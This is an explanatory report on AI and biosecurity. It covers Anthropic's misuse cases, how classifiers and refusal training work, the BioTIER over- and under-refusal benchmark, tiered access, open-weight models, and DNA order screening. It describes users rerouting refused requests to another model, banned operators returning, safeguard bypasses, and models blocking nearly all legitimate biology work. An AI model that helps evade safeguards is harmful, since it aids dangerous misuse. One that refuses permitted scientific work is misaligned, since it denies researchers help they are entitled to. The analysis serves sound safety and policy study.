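AI companies can see some of how people actually use their models, which tests, trials and exercises cannot show. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It knew of no other private company that had published such evidence about its own products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

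### Five cases from one company

In two of the cases, scientists were working on changes that could make viruses more dangerous. In another, a scientist applied for a grant to study how certain viruses disable the body's defences. The remaining two involved designing toxins on a computer, mostly for medical uses. The users were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, and they had disguised their location or gone through a reseller. None of them used Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

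The investigation of the first virus case began when a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. Both the research and the plan to carry it out at a military institute worried Anthropic's staff. They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer had arranged for another company's model to handle questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected, but the platform's operator was using Claude again within days.

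The safeguards made much more difference in some cases than in others. In the second virus case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers on the stronger models confined the exchange to two weaker ones. Anthropic judges that these gave limited and mostly clerical help. In the grant case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, and these projects involved experts working on new molecules.

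Anthropic does not know what any of these people intended. It describes them as working scientists and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm." One researcher told Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports, which looks suspicious, but scientists also have innocent reasons to keep unpublished work confidential. The company's head of threat intelligence called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic chose to err on the side of caution. In the toxin cases, it banned the accounts for breaking its location rules, so it did not have to decide what the researchers were planning.

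The same publication describes six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons work, including one in which users developed guidance software for a rocket and test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. One team thus investigated worrying uses of the same company's models in both biology and military technology. This supports the case for health and defence officials sharing findings about a model, though it does not show that one kind of misuse leads to the other.

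### What the records leave out

Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such use is. The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search would probably miss a lone individual with no link to a state, and it could not cover other companies' models or models that people run on their own computers. Even on its own service, Anthropic has agreements with some customers not to keep their conversations.

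Nobody can work out the true number of cases without knowing what share the company detects. Five detected cases would mean ten in total if it detects half of them, and 500 if it detects one in a hundred.

Companies could estimate that share with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose classifiers flag 20 worrying projects, a separate investigation finds ten, and four are on both lists. The investigation found a fifth of the flagged projects. If it also found a fifth of all worrying projects, its ten imply a total of about 50. The most careful users would probably avoid both kinds of detection, which would make the estimate too low.

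Records of misuse also have no control group, so they cannot show how far the work would have got without AI. A banned researcher may continue with a different model, a textbook or a colleague's advice, and in the first virus case the research continued to advance after the bans. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse.

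### How the safeguards work

The most basic safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train a model on examples of dangerous requests until it declines similar ones. The training can fail when a request does not resemble the examples. It can also make the model decline harmless questions that contain alarming words.

Classifiers are separate from the main model and check what users ask, what the model answers, or both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds one. Staff write rules that distinguish allowed from restricted content, produce training examples from them, and train the classifier on those examples. When the classifier detects restricted biology, the system passes the request to a less capable model. Keeping the classifier separate lets the company revise it without retraining the main model.

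Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data. A model cannot repeat a document that was not in its training data, but it may work out some of the contents from related material, or find the document if it can search the internet. Further training can restore some of what is missing, as it did with Evo 2. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may increasingly help users recreate abilities that a developer has deliberately left out.

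Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. Someone planning harm could ask a series of questions that each seem innocent, and only a reviewer who sees them together would notice the pattern. A risk report from Anthropic lists monitoring among several layers of protection, along with real-time classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting faults, and security for the model's weights.

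Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million questions, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. About one flag in 1,000 would be correct. A company can't ban everyone its classifier flags, so it needs people to investigate. The September cases show how uncertain investigators may still be afterwards.

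### How often models refuse

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured how often AI models answer questions they should refuse and how often they refuse harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 questions in this SecureBio benchmark, which appeared in July. Models should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous topics, and the other 149 concern dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to ask about. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many were written to come close to the boundary. The team asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times.

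The models correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the questions in the restricted group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, wrongly refusing about 34 of the 144. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The strictest models wrongly refused mainly borderline questions, so they would rarely have refused a student asking about basic cell biology.

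A model can become stricter without becoming much less useful. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the restricted questions, up from 45.5%, and answered almost as many harmless ones as before. Two other models had become more permissive, by 12 and 15 percentage points. Companies can change a model's safeguards after release, so a test result may be out of date within weeks.

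In the benchmark, many models also shared a weakness. On one topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, most of the 52 models answered every question they should have refused. That topic accounted for more than 40% of the mistakes made by each of the four strictest models. Safeguards from different companies therefore do not fail independently, so a government may not be able to rely on one company's model to refuse what another's has answered.

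A high refusal rate at one company is also less useful if people can use another company's model instead. The most permissive model in the study answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions at least some of the time. Marshall and colleagues therefore argue that all leading developers should agree on a minimum standard, although they acknowledge that identical rules could create more shared blind spots.

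These results may exaggerate the danger from permissive models, because the graders checked whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was right. An old model may answer every question and get many of them wrong. Some low scores may also reflect a policy disagreement, since a developer might reasonably decide to give ordinary users access to some of the dual-use material. But the results may also make strict models look safer than they are, because the testers asked each question only once per conversation and did not try to get around a refusal, whereas a determined user would.

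### The cost to honest scientists

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other uses sooner. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards would intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most users never ask about biology, so this average understates how often the safeguards affect biologists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of the model, reports that one testing company recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

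According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the blocking became a running joke, but some users also had sessions stop in the middle of a task. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, and the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came entirely from more accurate classification or partly from letting through a larger number of dangerous requests.

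Professional biologists, who had the most to gain from a powerful biology assistant, benefited much less because Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 researchers free or discounted subscriptions, but those in biology and chemistry could use only the company's second-best class of model.

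This loss is hard to measure. A vaccine researcher who gets a weaker answer may lose an afternoon or miss an idea that would have saved months. Excessive refusals could also reduce safety. If honest scientists move to a permissive model, they get used to working where nobody monitors for misuse, and the companies that offer such models gain customers. The platform in the first September case rerouted questions partly because its academic customers disliked being blocked.

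### Different access for different users

Tiered access is meant to avoid the choice between blocking everyone and trusting everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presents two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme.

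A vaccine laboratory that passes the checks can therefore get expert virology help that Fable would not provide, but it must identify itself and accept monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps conversations with Mythos for 30 days by default to check them for misuse. It is also developing a system that would run the misuse checks on a customer's own computers, for organisations that cannot send their data off-site.

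On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The effect is small for most scientists, but as with the figures for Fable 5's launch, the average may obscure a large loss for the few who work on viruses.

It is far easier to verify who someone is than what they intend to do. Marshall and colleagues also warn that people may share or fake credentials. The army scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed an identity check, and the scientists in the September cases were apparently affiliated with real institutions. A company running such a programme therefore has to decide which institutions and projects to trust, and it may know little about either.

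Small laboratories could struggle to prove that they are legitimate, especially in countries that a company does not serve. They may have good reasons to study dangerous diseases, since outbreaks often begin far from the best-known universities. Anthropic nevertheless concluded from its cases that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to verified users, because a classifier cannot tell what an expert intends. The argument is persuasive for expert work on dual-use topics, where a vaccine developer and someone in a weapons programme can ask the same question.

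### Safeguards under attack

People have got past the safeguards on AI models in tests. Most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in obtaining dual-use information despite the safeguards. Companies can often fix a weakness once they know about it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reports that a new classifier stopped one known bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases. That bypass concerned cybersecurity, and the figure does not apply to unreported methods.

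A 99% success rate also protects less well against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would work. If monitoring led the company to close the account after five attempts, the chance would be about 5%. Classifiers and account monitoring protect much better together than either does alone, provided that a banned user cannot easily return. In the first September case the operator returned, which suggests that keeping banned users out is currently one of the weaker parts of the system.

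### Why open-weight models are different

Most of these safeguards depend on a company running the model itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier or account monitoring. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but users can weaken that with further training. Before any modification by users, the best open-weight model in BioTIER refused 47.1% of the restricted questions, about half the rate of the strictest closed models.

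Removing hazardous training data is the main exception, since every copy of the model then lacks that knowledge. A user can still train the model on the missing material, but that takes data, computing power and some expertise. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which could add classifiers and monitoring of their own.

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Marshall and colleagues cite a four-month estimate from the research group Epoch AI, made in May. Both estimates concern general ability, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

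If the gap in biology is similar, the safeguards on a new closed model keep its abilities away from unverified users for only about three months. Researchers need much longer than that to find out how dangerous those abilities are. Active Site published the results of its laboratory trial about eight months after starting it. At that pace, results from a trial started on the day a closed model was released would appear months after people could download a comparable model.

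Copying may help keep the gap small. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories, including the maker of Kimi, of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. It says that a copied model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the answers contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants to protect its technology, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. But its claim about biological abilities is plausible, because better general reasoning would help with biology as with other subjects.

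Developers of open-weight models often argue that a release adds little risk if something similar is already available, as Reflection AI did when it compared Beam with Kimi K3. The argument is reasonable for one model but weaker when every developer uses it. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last public one, ten releases could each pass this comparison and together add up to a large increase in capability that nobody assessed.

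### Whether to release biological AI models openly

Many biological AI models are also open, and the case for openness is stronger for these tools. Scientists can check how an open model works, adapt it to a neglected disease and use it without paying a company. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude made more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times as fast on average. Although Anthropic restricts Claude's biological abilities, it published the improved code, partly because its own earlier protein design work had cost up to $10,000 in computing per target, more than most researchers can afford.

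The main argument against open release is that nobody can recall the copies if a tool later proves far more useful for harm than its developer thought. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often skip basic safety assessments before publishing their tools. An assessment would at least show which tools need closer review.

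Defenders of openness can point out that withholding a tool achieves less if an AI agent can rebuild it from the published paper, as agents have done in SecureBio's tests. Withholding still has some benefit, because rebuilding takes effort and the copy may be worse. The possibility of rebuilding is also a reason to consider safety before publishing the paper.

Few people want to restrict every tool, which narrows the disagreement. Limits on the tools in the highest category of RAND's risk index would not affect most work on protein structure or drug design. A developer could publish most models freely and offer the few most worrying ones only to verified users, though this would make access harder for scientists who cannot easily get verified.

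Governments and funders could also control data instead of models. Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's August report, told Axios that legitimate scientists should have tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. This has an advantage over withholding a model, because anyone trying to rebuild the model would still need the data. It works only for unpublished data, so funders would have to set the conditions before an experiment begins.

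## Screening of DNA orders

Controls on models and data are much less effective once someone has a capable open-weight model. But a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical DNA or RNA. Laboratories often buy this material from specialised companies, which make it from sequences customers submit online. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point, because a company can check the sequence before it becomes a molecule that can multiply in a living thing.

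Screening of DNA orders is older than today's AI. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private companies began to look for ways to prevent misuse. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first screening software to the mid-2000s and the first American government guidance, which was voluntary, to 2010.

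### How suppliers check an order

Most suppliers that screen orders start with software that compares each order with a large database of known sequences. Some of these are "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The software flags an order if its closest match is a sequence of concern and clears it otherwise (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond sequence similarity*).

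Screening software may flag a harmless order because the lists of concern depend mainly on which organism a sequence comes from, and a dangerous bacterium has many genes that do routine jobs unrelated to disease. The software may also clear a hazardous sequence that does not closely resemble anything on the lists.

The supplier also checks the customer. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that every supplier should at least verify an institutional email address, an affiliation and a delivery address. For riskier orders, the supplier could also ask for a licence or contact the institution's biosafety officer. Abel and colleagues regard customer checks as an independent safeguard against deliberate misuse, but not a substitute for checking the sequence. An honest customer can still order something dangerous by mistake.

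An employee reviews doubtful orders. Suppose the software flags a vaccine researcher's order for an influenza virus gene. The employee looks up the laboratory, asks what the gene is for and approves the order. If the same order came from a new company that could not explain why it wanted the gene, the employee should refuse it and tell the authorities.

Suppliers also keep records of orders, which are useful even when the other checks fail. If a synthetic pathogen caused an outbreak, investigators could search these records for matching sequences. This might speed up attribution, but there would be no order record for a pathogen taken from nature or from a laboratory's own collection.

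### False alarms and missed orders

If a supplier makes its screening software more sensitive, the software will also flag more harmless orders. This is a serious drawback when dangerous orders are very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers receive ten million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and can choose between two settings.

| Invented figures | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
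|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless orders flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmless orders flagged | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous orders flagged, on average | 8 | 9.5 |
| Dangerous orders missed, on average | 2 | 0.5 |

The strict setting catches 1.5 more dangerous orders a year and creates 90,000 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to review, the extra work would take 15,000 hours and, at $60 an hour, cost $900,000, or $600,000 for each extra dangerous order caught. That cost would be small compared with the harm prevented if even a small fraction of those orders would have led to an epidemic, but suppliers would pay it and most of the benefit would go to others.

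The people who review the flags also make mistakes, and they may make more of them when almost every flag is false. Suppose reviewers approve 5% of flagged dangerous orders under the lenient setting, but 20% under the strict one because they are hurried and bored. Both settings then stop 7.6 dangerous orders (8 × 0.95 for the lenient and 9.5 × 0.8 for the strict), so suppliers would spend more on the strict setting without stopping any more of them.

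Real error rates can be much higher than those in the example. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test of BLAST, a widely used program for finding similar sequences. On average, 34% of its results wrongly indicated a similarity to sequences of concern. The test did not use a normal stream of customer orders, so a supplier's rate could be very different. Still, the result helps explain why suppliers use specialised software instead of relying on a general search program alone.

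Better information about customers can reduce the trade-off. Reviewers need less time to check a flagged order from a known vaccine laboratory than the same order from an unknown customer, so they can concentrate on unknown customers. But they may become too trusting of people at respectable institutions.

### The 2025 test against AI-designed proteins

Biological AI models can propose proteins that resemble a known one in shape but have a different sequence, so software that looks for similar sequences may miss them. A team led by Microsoft researchers studied this problem in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, October 2025). According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the senior author's page about the work, the team worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to test and improve screening methods.

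The team used AI to generate altered versions of hazardous proteins and ran the corresponding sequences through the screening software. Nobody made the proteins themselves. Jacob Beal, a co-author whose group makes one of the screening tools, submitted 10,000 versions of one toxin. He told The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that his software caught almost none of them.

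The developers then updated their software. *Red-teaming as an imperative* reports a 97% detection rate after the update. Beal's result came from one tool and one toxin, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the improvement was clearly large.

A 3% miss rate would still let through 300 of 10,000 designs, but a design that escapes detection is dangerous only if the protein works, and the team had merely predicted that the altered proteins might. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins to test how well such designs function. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) take its results as evidence that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the updated software. They expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve.

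In the same paper, the researchers tested the updated software on shorter pieces of DNA, using 5,505 hazardous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones. Two of the four tools reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA). The third missed too many hazardous pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than real screening in one respect, because the team included only hazardous sequences that at least three of the four tools had already detected at full length. The test therefore measured whether the tools could detect parts of those sequences, not how often they would miss a new threat.

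The test is also a poor guide to how often the tools would raise false alarms on real orders. Wittmann and colleagues scored each tool from −1 to 1, where 1 means every sequence was labelled correctly and 0 means the labels were no better than chance. For 50-nucleotide pieces, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. But 84% of the test sequences were hazardous, whereas almost no real orders are. A tool that caught 90% of hazardous sequences and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones would score about 0.70 on such a test. If only one order in a million were hazardous, the same tool would score less than 0.01, because nearly all its flags would be wrong.

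The data that help developers improve a screening tool could also help someone evade it, so for both studies the team published the main findings and withheld the sensitive data. Researchers can request access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. This lets specialists check the work, but IBBIS has to judge who has a good reason to see the data.

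Developers are working on software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of only checking what it resembles. Wittmann and colleagues reported in July 2026 that no such system was ready for use. Another idea is to mark AI-generated designs so that suppliers can recognise where they came from. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a prototype from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in an AI-generated protein without degrading its function. Watermarking would work only for designs from AI tools whose developers had adopted it, so an order without a watermark could still be dangerous or AI-designed.

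### Benchtop machines

A laboratory can also make its own DNA with a benchtop synthesiser. No supplier then sees the sequence, so nobody outside the laboratory can refuse to make it. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience said that American policy encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their customers, much as DNA suppliers do.

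Checking the buyer of a machine is weaker than checking every order, because it happens only once. The machine may stay in use for years, and the owner may sell it or let others use it. The new American policy of November 2026 therefore goes further. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a machine covered by the policy must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. It may work offline only under limited conditions.

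The rule does not cover machines already in use. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, raises this objection in Wang (王, 2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require this. The gap should shrink as laboratories replace their equipment, though that could take many years.

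### How many suppliers screen

IBBIS maps DNA suppliers worldwide. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, fewer than one in ten, have screening that is identifiable from public information. Others may screen without announcing it. The map also gives a tiny firm the same weight as a market leader, and many of the largest suppliers do screen, so the share of orders screened is probably much higher than a tenth.

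Many of the companies that screen belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009. Its members follow a common protocol. *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-enabled threats, reports that the consortium has updated the protocol twice in response to benchtop machines, better screening technology and AI. Early versions covered only sequences found uniquely in regulated organisms. The 2024 version focuses on the genes in those organisms that contribute to disease or toxicity, which should reduce unnecessary flags.

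Screening protocols do not always work. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which researchers placed orders for a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which together would have been enough to reconstruct it. The 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. This was partly a failure of the rules, because law and industry practice did not clearly require the companies to stop these orders.

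That result should worry governments more than the 3% of AI-designed variants that escaped detection in the other study, because the test needed no AI design and the customer had no working laboratory. Better software would have helped, and so would a customer check thorough enough to discover that the laboratory was missing.

Suppliers do not share a single standard for screening DNA orders. IBBIS runs the DNA Screening Standards Consortium, which is trying to agree on minimum expectations, but participation is voluntary. IBBIS also offers a screening tool, the Common Mechanism, which experts from four continents helped develop. It hosts the tool in Switzerland so that no country appears to control it. An international technical standard, ISO 20688-2, was published in 2024, but countries do not have to adopt it.

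Zakaria and colleagues argue that suppliers should be able to adopt screening in stages. A small supplier might begin with a basic sequence check, simple customer checks and a named person to handle suspicious orders, and add more advanced methods later. If governments demand the most advanced practice from the start, they argue, such suppliers may not take part at all. The advice is sensible for a country with no screening, provided that the basic level does not become permanent.

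Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has set more ambitious targets for 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and two colleagues call for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want to keep DNA cheap and easy for honest customers to buy, and to prevent would-be attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. This last aim is hard to combine with public accountability, because a list of suppliers that meet a standard also draws attention to those missing from it.

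### What governments require in late 2026

None of the governments furthest along in regulating DNA screening appears to have a law in force that requires every supplier to screen orders. The United States has the strongest rule in place, but it applies only to federally funded research and takes effect in stages.

| Place | Measure | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Condition of federal life sciences funding | In full force from October 2027 |
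| European Union | Biotech Act | Binding on suppliers if adopted | Proposed; ministers first debated it in June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Voluntary | In use |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Binding on suppliers if adopted | Still a bill in mid-2026 |

The American policy replaces a framework from 2024, which also tied screening to federal funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the 2024 framework would have covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides from April 2025 and at least 50 from October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

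Under the new policy, scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesis machines, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Perhaps most importantly, companies can no longer simply declare that they comply. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, will set standards for screening systems and verify the systems, while the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

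An institution can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years if even one of its researchers breaks the rules. Enforcement will depend on whether NIST has the money to do its part, because the policy makes the agency's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time.

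The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may find it easiest to screen everyone, but those whose customers all lack it have little reason to screen. People planning an attack are also unlikely to seek federal funding, so the policy would probably not cover them.

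Only Congress can close this gap fully. In June 2026 scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The trade magazine Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News printed it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included heads of major AI companies as well as AI sceptics. The letter describes the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological risk as "genuinely mixed" and argues that the case for screening does not depend on it, which is probably why both groups could sign.

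Bipartisan bills are before both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. The House bill was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to agree on a single text that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers, and that the next Congress can pass early.

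The European Commission's proposal, presented in December 2025, is broader than the American policy because it applies regardless of research funding. It would require suppliers to screen orders and report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines to have built-in screening. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held their first policy debate on the proposal the following June, after agreeing their position on a companion law. The British guidance covers customers, sequences and benchtop machines, but is not legally binding.

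### Cost, gaps between countries and state programmes

Screening costs money, and suppliers that skip it can sell more cheaply and deliver faster, so even customers with legitimate purposes may prefer them. A voluntary system puts companies that screen at a disadvantage, which helps explain why major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market. Such a law would stop competitors in the same market from gaining an advantage by avoiding the cost of screening, though the cost itself would remain.

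Zakaria and colleagues cite studies of the UK and the EU which found that the likely benefits of screening exceed its costs. Zakaria also led the EU study, and some of the co-authors work for organisations that promote or provide screening. The conclusion is still plausible, given how much damage an epidemic does, but any such calculation depends on the chance that screening prevents one, which nobody knows. The burden on science is also easy to overlook. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who supports the American policy, expects it to create much extra work for biosafety officers.

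Differences between countries are a more serious problem. DNA is easy to post, so a suspicious customer may avoid strict rules in one country by ordering from a supplier in another. IBBIS interviewed people in 15 African countries, where researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of the countries have clear regulations on DNA synthesis. Zakaria and colleagues found that in many places governments have not considered screening, though nobody opposes it.

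Large markets may be able to spread their standards abroad. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to American customers. A supplier that sells only in its own region would not have this incentive, and might need free software, training and a national authority where it could report suspicious orders.

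State programmes can avoid screening altogether, since a government can make its own DNA or use natural strains. Screening would not have stopped the Soviet programme, whose stockpile consisted of unmodified strains, or Aum Shinrikyo's attempts and the 2001 anthrax letters, which did not involve synthetic DNA either. Gronvall points out that there are now many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch.

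Supporters can reply that screening is meant to stop people who lack a state's laboratories and collections of pathogens. If AI gives more of these people the knowledge to attempt dangerous work, ordering DNA may be one of their few practical options. Screening is much less useful against an insider, who would probably pass a customer check.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 roundtable thought that safeguards outside the AI model, such as synthesis screening, were currently among the most practical ways to reduce risk. Screening does not rely on an AI company's refusals or filters, so it can still work when they fail. Gronvall considers screening necessary, but she would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

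## Laboratory safety, disease surveillance and emergency response

DNA screening cannot stop a technician from catching a disease from a natural sample, or a virus from spreading from farm animals to people. Safer laboratories would help protect the technician, while disease surveillance and emergency response can limit the harm in both cases and after a deliberate attack.

### Why AI may lead to more accidents

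Most research on AI and biology concerns deliberate misuse. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that accidents deserve more attention. It expects AI to make biological work faster and more common, and to bring in people who could not have attempted it before. Some of them will work in what it calls the "gray zone", which includes hobbyists, new companies and underfunded laboratories that handle dangerous materials at the edge of normal oversight. They have no clear intention of causing harm, but they may have no biosafety staff.

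A modest number of inexperienced laboratories could cause most of the accidents. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 established laboratories each have a 1% chance a year of infecting a worker, which gives about ten infections a year. If 500 new laboratories open, each with a 4% chance, they add about 20 more, tripling the number of infections while increasing the number of laboratories by half.

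Nobody has measured whether this is happening. AI could also make laboratories safer, for example by reminding a beginner of a step or by letting a robot handle the sample. The trend GovAI describes may have begun before AI contributed much to it. A former senior health official in the Trump administration told Axios that the number of laboratories doing risky research had gone up "regardless of the science and AI and all that".

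### What the accident figures leave out

The best worldwide figures come from Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They searched journals and news reports and found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 incidents in which a pathogen escaped.

That is about 14 infections a year worldwide, which is almost certainly far too low. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, which discusses the same data, notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. If only one infection in 20 became public, the true total would be about 6,200. The death rate of 2.6% may be too high, because a death is more likely to make the news than a mild fever.

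The figures are also a poor guide to the worst accidents, because these are so rare. The Sverdlovsk release of 1979 killed at least 68 people, more than eight times the total deaths in the 22 years that Blacksell and colleagues studied. An average over a period without such an accident will understate the long-run risk.

### Containment, training and reporting

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, depending on what they handle. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill. At level 2, which covers *Salmonella* and many other common pathogens, staff restrict access and use ventilated cabinets for work that could create a spray. Level 3 is for serious diseases that spread through the air, such as tuberculosis, and ventilation draws air into the laboratory so that contaminated air does not leak out. At level 4, scientists studying viruses such as Ebola wear sealed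 suits or handle the viruses inside sealed cabinets.

At least half of the deaths that Blacksell and colleagues found involved pathogens that laboratories usually handle at level 2, although the highest levels attract the most public concern. Meningitis bacteria killed three people and *Salmonella* killed one. Far more people work at level 2, so these deaths do not show that the work is more dangerous, but safety rules limited to a few famous viruses would miss much of the problem.

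Chatham House attributes most accidents to avoidable human error and inadequate procedures, so better training and equipment should prevent many of them, as they have in the past. In the late nineteenth century, laboratory workers often caught typhoid because they sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth, and fatal bacterial infections fell sharply after laboratories adopted modern safety cabinets in the 1960s.

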